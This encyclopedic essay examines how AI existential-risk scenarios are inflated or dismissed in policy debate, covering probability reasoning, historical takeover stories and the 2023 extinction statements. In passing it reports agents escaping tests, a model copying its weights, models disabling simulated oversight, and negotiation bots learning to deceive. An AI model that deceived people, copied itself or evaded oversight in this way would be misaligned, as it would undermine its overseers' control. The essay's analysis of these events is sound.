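# Political rhetoric about AI risk and the use of unlikely danger scenarios in policy debate

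## What an unlikely danger scenario is and how to test one

Political debate about artificial intelligence (AI) depends unusually heavily on events that nobody has seen. Politicians, company heads, campaigners and journalists argue for and against laws by describing what AI systems might one day do, such as slipping out of human control or causing human extinction. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, all raised this kind of worry, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries. Governments took it up in 2023, and it became less abstract in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests.

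Some people who invoke these dangers present them as nearer or better proven than the evidence allows, while others dismiss them without examining them. A listener needs some definitions and a little arithmetic to tell either habit from honest argument.

### The terms

A danger scenario is a chain of events ending in harm that someone presents as a reason for or against a policy. The best-known one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), an essay from the think tank Brookings, retells it. In it, a vastly capable AI whose only goal is to make paper clips takes resources from everything else, then fights the people who try to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paper clips.

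An escaped agent is an AI agent that acts without permission outside the computer environment its operators meant it to stay in. For example, an agent told to attack a practice network has escaped if it reaches the open internet and breaks into a real company, even if it is easy to switch off.

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably stop or correct an AI system. For instance, an agent might copy itself to rented machines in several countries and start new copies faster than anyone can shut the old ones down. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which nobody controls the system any longer and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026, before the summer's escapes, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at the level required for loss of control.

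Legal and expert definitions of "loss of control" also differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compare several. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that would include a chatbot that answers in French when the user asked for English. An expert statement from Singapore requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. An advocate can therefore prove that a mild failure occurs and use the same term to warn of a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues fear that this invites "crying wolf", and they propose three degrees: deviation, which people can contain fairly easily; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as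 human extinction.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide it into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in comfort but permanently lose any real influence over civilisation's direction. Each outcome needs its own argument. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so proving that AI could wreck a financial system or start a regional war is far from proving that it could kill everyone.

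Inflation means presenting a danger as more likely, nearer, larger or better established than the evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Researchers had presented the code and weights to the model as its own. A speaker who turned that result into "AI is already copying itself across the internet" would be inflating the danger.

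Dismissal means rejecting a danger without addressing the evidence or the steps that lead to it. In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng reportedly said that worrying about existential risk from AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. On its own, the comparison is dismissal because it doesn't identify a step that would fail. The Brookings essay repeats it after arguing at length that human-level AI is remote, so there it summarises an argument that readers can check.

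### Five parts of one claim

A speaker might say, "AI is already breaking out of the laboratory, and unless Congress halts it, it will destroy us." That sentence contains at least five claims.

1. What somebody observed: which system did what, and under which conditions.
2. What the speaker infers from it, for example that an agent which got out of a test would also get out of a bank's network.
3. How likely the final outcome is, and by when.
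4. How bad it would be.
5. What policy the speaker wants.

The parts of a scenario need different kinds of evidence. Server logs can establish what an agent did, but not whether a later, stronger agent would survive a determined effort to shut it down, or whether a halt would work and what it would cost. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that support for one step in a pathway does not automatically extend to the whole. Speakers on both sides benefit from presenting the parts together, because a sound observation makes a shaky forecast seem more credible, and an unpopular policy makes a sound observation easier to doubt.

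### A five-step scenario in numbers

Suppose a laboratory runs a capable agent through a difficult test, where each run is an episode. The figures below are invented. Each is the conditional probability of a step, given that every step above it has happened.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves its test environment | 0.9 | 90% |
| It reaches outside systems | 0.8 | 72% |
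| It survives discovery | 0.3 | 21.6% |
| It gains resources | 0.2 | 4.32% |
| It resists all attempts to stop it | 0.1 | 0.432% |

So about 0.43% of episodes, or one in 231, run to the end. The steps do not have to be independent for the multiplication to work, because the conditional probabilities already account for the connections between them. It goes wrong when someone estimates each step in isolation. An agent clever enough to survive discovery is probably also good at getting money, and ignoring this makes the later estimates too low.

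The chance of a complete run is 0.432% per episode, so the chance of at least one over 100 episodes is 1 − (1 − 0.00432)^100, or about 35%. Using the same table, a campaigner can correctly quote 35% and an opponent 0.43%.

In this invented world, an agent reaches outside systems in 72% of episodes, so alarming news would be common even though catastrophe would be rare. This news would not change the forecast much. Once an agent has reached outside systems, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%, up from 0.43%. Anyone who says that an escape proves the rest of the scenario has to explain why the last three probabilities should rise too.

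The result depends almost entirely on those three figures, which have the least evidence behind them. Doubling each one raises the result to 3.5% per episode and 97% over a hundred episodes, while halving each one lowers it to 0.05% and 5%.

The structure of a long chain of premises also pushes the estimate down. Carlsmith (2021) made such an argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and listed its biases. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total, and they struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. He treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound because a catastrophe could also happen if some premises are false. In a May 2022 note, he put the overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies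 the probabilities of seven uncertain events to estimate how likely AI is to become capable of transforming the economy by 2043. It acknowledges that this structure nearly guarantees a small probability and that the method can miss parallel paths.

Then there is the chance that the whole table is misconceived. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound" and X for the catastrophe, then

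P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the table has a 90% chance of being sound and that the danger is 5% per episode if it is not. The total danger is then 0.89% per episode, about double the table's answer, and most of it comes from the chance that the table is wrong. That chance matters more when the calculated figure is smaller.

The 35%, however, assumes that episodes are independent of one another, and they may not be. Suppose an episode can run to the end only if the monitoring software that every laboratory uses has a particular flaw. There is a 4.32% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, each episode has a 10% chance of running to the end. The average chance per episode is still 0.432%, but the chance of at least one complete run in a hundred episodes falls from 35% to about 4%. If the flaw does exist, people should expect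 about ten complete runs. People also learn, so a near miss in episode 12 may lead to better safeguards in episode 13. The 35% has no time frame either, since a hundred episodes could take a week or thirty years. Nor does the table measure how bad the outcome would be. Its last row describes an agent that nobody can stop, and it would need more rows to get from there to extinction.

### Why a detailed story convinces

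Every row added to that table either lowers the final figure or leaves it unchanged, but listeners tend to feel that added details make a scenario more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman named Linda, who was outspoken, bright and, as a student, active against discrimination. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some might have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman had another group rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the longer one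 higher. Training reduced the error but did not eliminate it, as 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it.

Tversky and Kahneman's test on forecasters is the closest to politics. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and its average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and its average answer was 0.47%. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause.

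Adding a motive can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. People thought it more likely that a man under investigation had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee at all. Popular AI stories usually give the machine a motive, such as resentment or a wish to live. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the danger does not depend on hostility, since badly specified goals or careless deployment could do the damage. If so, the film version is more persuasive but less probable than a scenario without a hostile machine. Many listeners think of the film version anyway. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, observes that the world has rarely come close to ending, so experts and the public alike rely on examples that come easily to mind, often *The Terminator*.

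Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios useful for stirring the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but misleading as the main way to judge probability. They also noted the opposite bias, in which people underrate outcomes that can come about in many different unlikely ways. An audience may well overrate the likelihood of one detailed story about an escaped agent and underrate the vaguer prospect that some AI system does something irreversible in a way nobody has described.

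Fear can also distort how people judge a scenario. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and largely stop considering its likelihood. In his example, a person would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing $900 and the same $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk. A frightened audience may therefore react the same way to a probability of 0.43% as to one of 35%. People can also neglect probability by treating a real risk as if it were zero. Sunstein warns that political actors, including public-spirited ones, can exploit this neglect. He allows one exception, that planning for the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign a probability at all. How far this exception applies to loss of control of AI is disputed. Some of the experts cited by Bengio and colleagues find loss of control implausible,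 while others think it likely enough to deserve attention.

### Small chances of great harm

A danger should not be ignored just because it is unlikely. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay on public argument about risk, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the bigger the possible damage, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a crude ceiling for a technology that might endanger the species. The invented 0.43% is some 43,000 times higher. Price concludes that whoever wants to set the danger aside needs a far stronger case than whoever wants to examine it.

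That is a persuasive rule for deciding what to examine but a weaker one for deciding what to do, because precautions can be expensive or useless. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

The principle also seems to support absurd conclusions. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out. The threat is absurd, but its size can grow much faster than its plausibility shrinks. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the example into a dialogue and added numbers. The mugger wants a wallet worth one happy day to its owner, Pascal. Pascal gives him one chance in 10 quadrillion of having magic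 powers and keeping his word, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is about 100 days, compared with the one day Pascal would lose. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. The same reasoning can support any political cause, because the speaker who imagines the larger harm wins. One speaker might imagine a machine that kills everyone unless the state bans it, and another might imagine a plague that kills everyone unless the state speeds up the machine's development.

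Price answers that the objection barely applies to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Price is right about the size of the numbers, but the answer depends on those claims being credible. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, shows that the problem remains without the magic, since a mugger can make the same offer using plausible facts about the long-term future.

A rough check is to count only people now alive. An argument that works only when quadrillions of imaginary people are added is a Pascal's mugging. If the five steps ended in the death of all eight billion people, halving the 0.43% probability would save about 17 million lives in expectation per episode, which is a case for action in ordinary cost-benefit terms. At one chance in 10 quadrillion, the expected loss from the same eight billion deaths is less than a millionth of one life.

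### Common moves

Four moves recur among those who dismiss a danger.

- "Science fiction." Where an idea first appeared has no bearing on whether it is true; *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, a short online post, points to a 1958 story about a machine whose picture wins an art prize, which happened in Colorado in 2022. A reader's reply there gives the better version, that a takeover would need several further things which so far exist only in fiction, and that is an argument about steps.
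- "Hoax." This accuses the speaker of lying, so it needs evidence of what the speaker believes, and it leaves every step of the scenario standing.
- Motive-guessing. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which Price criticises, called talk of AI doomsday a magician's sleight of hand that suits technology firms. Anyone can play: Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor, and its argument about timing is no worse for it.
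- "No evidence." The questions to ask are for which step, and as of when. Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" in July 2025 that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician, a claim about one ability at one date, and out of date by the end of 2026.

Those who inflate a danger have at least three.

- Dropping the test conditions. In a stress test, an experiment that puts a model in a contrived situation to see whether it will misbehave, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight system. Leave out the instruction and the simulation, and the result sounds like mutiny.
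- Treating possible as probable. The evidence supports "could", and by the end of the speech the verb is "will".
- Giving no date. A forecast without one can never fail, and a probability without one means little: the seven-event method that gave less than 1% by 2043 gave about 41% by 2100.

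## Machine takeover stories and their critics before 2023

Samuel Butler, an English novelist, suggested in the nineteenth century that machines might come to rule people. The scientists Turing and Wiener both cited him when they took up the idea. Turing, Wiener and Good made different claims with different degrees of confidence, though campaigners now often quote them together as if they had issued the same warning.

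### Turing, Wiener and Good

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c.1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing asked listeners to suppose, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible. He said the machines would then probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In another radio talk that year, he called the danger remote but not astronomically remote, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. The harm he named in that second talk was humiliation. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species would feel "greatly humbled". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted the second talk in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re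 Wrong* (2019) but left out the time frame.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and may therefore be dangerous, even if they are no cleverer than their makers. His evidence that machines could exceed these limitations was a draughts program that could learn to beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The danger came from speed, because people might understand everything a machine does but too late to intervene. A bottle factory set to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

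Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what people ask for. He advised checking that the "purpose put into the machine" is what people really want. He gave no date for any catastrophe and declined even to predict when a machine would play master-level chess.

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed forecasts, fairly lists his twentieth-century forecast. The missed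 deadline doesn't refute his argument about what would follow, but that argument has a gap, because the explosion may stall if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Good also argued for building the machine, and he opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An online collection of quotations from Good omits that condition. By 1998 he had changed his mind and suspected that "survival" in his opening should read "extinction", according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013).

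### Grey goo

Governments encountered an early story of runaway machines in nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If copying takes 1,000 seconds, one machine becomes about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but noted that they would run out of raw materials long before then. "Grey goo" was the name for replicators that escape and consume the living world.

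Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide audience in April 2000 with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired*. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up certain lines of research altogether.

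That same month the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas examined the scenario in detail. Replicators give off heat as they work, so the faster they work, the easier they are to detect. Freitas calculated that goo slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need some 20 months to consume all living matter, which would leave time to respond.

Politicians didn't adopt relinquishment. In December 2003 the United States passed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years and ordering a study of safeguards that was to consider self-replicating machines. In Britain, newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the expression. The scare may have helped to prompt a useful inquiry, which the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out. Their 2004 report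 found no evidence that such machines were possible. It dealt mostly with a more ordinary hazard, tiny particles already going into products, and recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals.

The grey goo scenario also damaged Drexler's own cause. In 2003 Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who thought Drexler's machines impossible, accused him of frightening children. The next year Drexler and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that nobody needs free-roaming replicators because a fixed desktop factory could make the same goods more efficiently. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He retreated only from the claim that someone would build such a thing by accident. He did not declare it physically impossible, and he and Phoenix still worried about weapons built deliberately.

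### What the paperclips were for

Bostrom published his paperclip story in 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He chose a silly goal, making paperclips, to show that intelligence is separate from good sense about what is worth doing. He later called this principle the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves.

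The story's other premise is that very different goals require the same intermediate steps. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, objected that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replied that machines don't need the instinct, because a machine that is switched off can't complete its task.

Neither premise is a prediction that a machine will make paperclips. The story would be a very weak forecast, since each added detail makes it less likely, but critics often attacked it as one. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker mocked the idea of a machine intelligent enough to rearrange matter but unable to see that nobody wanted this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar objection. But the imagined machine may understand perfectly well that people object and carry on anyway, because their objections don't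 count towards its goal.

Pinker's other objection was stronger. He asked why people able to build such a machine would give it control of the world without testing it. The thought experiment does not refute this, because it shows only that a dangerous combination of ability and purpose is possible, not that engineers would build such a machine or release it.

Critics also often explained the takeover story by pointing to the people who told it. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that Silicon Valley feared a ruthless maximiser because its own companies behaved like one. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that the theory came from Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and Yudkowsky, and that technology tycoons adopted it later.

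### The demon and the planet Mars

On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that he had warned "in no uncertain terms" of the biggest existential threat to mankind. In the fuller quotation in Silicon Republic, Musk was less certain, saying that he was guessing and that the biggest threat was "probably" AI. He then called for regulatory oversight.

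His demon metaphor added malice to Wiener's older argument, which drew on tales of magic that carries out commands literally. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is closer to Wiener's view because it compares AI to construction workers, who kill ants without hating them.

In February 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that working to stop AI from turning evil would be like "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said the problem might become pressing in hundreds or thousands of years, but that nobody could work on it productively yet. He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

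Ng's full argument is better than the one-line version. Research time is scarce, and job losses were a nearer problem. Ng also thought that human-level AI would need algorithms significantly different from those of 2015, in which case safety work on the existing ones might have been wasted.

The analogy depends, however, on a long lead time. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that makes this explicit: "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out." Russell objects that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also rejects the comparison with Mars, because nobody was moving billions of people there, while companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He thinks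 a better analogy would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive makes waiting riskier. Suppose a solution takes 25 years to develop, and dangerous AI has a 90% chance of being centuries away and a 10% chance of being 30 years away. Ng is then probably right, but anyone who waits more than five years to start runs a 10% risk of finishing too late. In a May 2015 interview reprinted by the blog Ciencia en Canoa (2015), Ng himself said he didn't know what would happen in five years, which is hard to reconcile with confidence about the next few hundred.

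Russell's asteroid analogy also has a weakness. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path, while safety researchers in 2015 had to guess what kind of machine they were preparing for. This uncertainty favours a modest, exploratory effort over an emergency programme, though it doesn't justify doing nothing.

### The Facebook bots

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) described chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each bot received its own values for the items but not its partner's, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers, from Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology, trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had it negotiate with another copy and rewarded it for good deals.

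If both copies learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language, because the reward depended only on the deal. So the researchers kept one copy fixed and regularly retrained the other on human conversations. The paper mentions the drift only in passing. In a 14 June post about the research, Facebook added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating".

*How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017), published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traced how the story spread. On 14 July the design site Co.Design printed an exchange in which one bot repeatedly said "to me", and reported that Facebook had opted for plain English. The next day Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called such talk "pretty irresponsible", and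 Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. At the end of July the website Inquisitr combined the bots' exchange with Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Tech Times followed, then the news agency IANS, which wrongly placed the incident just after Musk and Zuckerberg's quarrel, and then much of the Indian press.

By then, news outlets were presenting the experiment as an emergency. The *Telegraph*'s headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language." Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that "things got out of hand". In fact, the researchers had changed the experiment's settings because they wanted bots that could talk to people. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that, by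 that standard, every AI researcher shuts down AI whenever they stop a job on a computer.

Headline writers passed over the finding that some of the bots pretended to want a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a concession. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. The deception was small and took place in a bargaining game, but it bears more directly on whether people can trust an AI agent than the garbled English does.

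The reported language also had some basis in fact. Researchers have repeatedly seen agents develop their own signals when they train together, and future agents might do so in ways people struggle to monitor (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). A reporter could have described this accurately in 2017 without mentioning a shutdown or the Terminator.

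### Scepticism as a political tool

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), published two papers in 2018 about the debate over AI risk. In GCRI's *October Newsletter* he wrote that AI debates reminded him of debates over global warming, because highly profitable industries drive both risks.

*Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* distinguishes doubt meant to improve understanding from doubt voiced publicly for other purposes, which Baum calls politicised. His model is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s tried to avoid regulation by promoting the idea that the science on cancer was unsettled. Fossil fuel interests later did the same with climate science. Baum found no comparable campaign about superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than humans) and judged most of the sceptics' work to be honest debate. He saw only hints of politicisation,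 such as academics protecting their field's funding after earlier hype had led to cuts.

He nevertheless expected such a campaign to work well if it came, because the people who know the technology best would also be building it, some of their employers run the platforms where the public gets its news, and no safe experiment could settle the question. Baum also noted that a company could do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental good works.

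The companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*, is about remedies. Its main example is Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. A survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, Pinker's own university. Baum prefers prevention because people keep using false information even after they accept a correction. He suggests educating prominent speakers, warning audiences in advance and damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation. To support the last suggestion, he cites an experiment in which American state legislators made fewer false statements after receiving letters about how a bad fact-check could hurt them politically.

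The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the most important point, which is whether there was settled science to deny. Tobacco and oil companies cast doubt on findings that most relevant scientists accepted, but in 2018 experts disagreed about whether superintelligence was even possible, as Baum acknowledges. His definition also depends on a speaker's intent, which outsiders can rarely establish. He speculates about Pinker's motives while admitting that he has no documentation of them.

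The second paper stretches "misinformation" to include claims that may later prove false, so an honest expert who turned out to be wrong about an open question would count as having spread it. Combined with reputational punishment, this definition could discourage the disagreement that science needs. Baum warns that public criticism can backfire and notes that believers in superintelligence have motives too, but he wrote no matching paper on alarm as a political tool.

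### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several fluent paragraphs. It withheld the full version and released a much smaller one because it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. The company called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right, but headlines described GPT-2 as an AI "too dangerous" to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others complained that they could not check its results.

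OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, and in November OpenAI released the original. OpenAI reported that people found the model's output convincing and that outside researchers had adapted the model to write extremist propaganda, but said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 became a stock example for people who think AI companies exaggerate. They said that OpenAI had raised a false alarm and that later warnings deserved the same disbelief. They had a point about GPT-2, since no known wave of fakes followed its full release, and the delay probably prevented little harm. But OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, and its precaution delayed outside researchers' access to the full model by about nine months. It had warned of spam and fake news, so anyone who used GPT-2 to rebut warnings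 about human extinction was answering a claim that OpenAI had not made about the model.

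## 2023: extinction warnings reach governments

OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable successor to GPT-2, on 14 March 2023. Within weeks, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems. By November, 28 countries and the European Union had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI might cause catastrophic harm.

### The pause letter

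Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories did not act quickly. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on rules that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

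Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had helped create a popular image generator. The total reached 27,565 by early May, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 31,810. Some early names were fake. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter had spread before its planned release and that people had maliciously added other people's names.

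The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. Presenting these dangers as questions avoided the need to give probabilities or dates. It also placed propaganda, which was already a problem, alongside a conjectural loss of control of civilisation.

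They did make one flat assertion, that AI able to compete with humans can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote lists twelve works. One is Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, in which he multiplies his own estimates. Another is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, which discusses biased output and the environmental cost of large models. Researchers could measure bias in 2023, but nobody had yet observed a loss of control, so "shown" was too strong for the works on that risk.

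No leading laboratory paused. The institute thought that the companies would have liked to but felt too much pressure from competitors.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It states that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was easier for the heads of AI laboratories to sign because it did not ask anyone to stop anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu. Meta's leaders did not, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted the absence of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

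Read literally, the sentence ranks priorities. It does not specify how likely extinction is, when or how it might happen, or what anyone should do. People can sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two.

The comparison also lends AI some of the credibility of better-understood dangers. Historians have records of many pandemics, nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, and the number of remaining warheads is roughly known. Nobody has comparable evidence about extinction by AI. The sentence also compares human extinction, which is unprecedented, with familiar kinds of mass death that deserve attention even if they would leave survivors.

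The centre's publicity went further than its one-sentence statement. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the risk that the signatories had not made. The release also credited them with "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, though their signatures showed only that they were worried about it.

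At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think AI could wipe out humanity. He wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had taken the statement to put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as something to take seriously without panicking. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) criticised the ranking itself in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They pointed out that the sentence left out climate change and people who might use AI recklessly or maliciously. They thought such people would do any given kind of harm much sooner than a rogue machine. They also argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once, and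 that if they believed the danger was some way off, nearer harms should come first.

The dilemma does not apply to people who expect the danger in ten or twenty years and think preparing for it will take as long. They can consistently want that work to begin now without wanting to switch off GPT-4. It applies more to the company heads, who called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and kept building stronger systems.

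### Brussels and Bletchley

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her annual speech to the European Parliament. Von der Leyen (2023) told members not to underestimate "the very real threats" from AI and then read out the whole extinction statement, attributing it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. Extinction, which the statement described as a risk that deserved priority, was her only example of a "very real" threat.

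She then used the warning to argue for what the Commission already wanted. She asked for quick adoption of the EU's AI Act, a global scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change, and access to European supercomputers for AI start-ups. The Commission had proposed the act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring and policing, and the supercomputers would help companies train more AI. Only the panel clearly addressed the uncertainty the quotation raised.

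In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The guests endorsed a declaration, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, which says that substantial risks "may arise" from misuse or from "unintended issues of control". It says there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" but doesn't mention extinction. A UK government press release listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the particular concerns.

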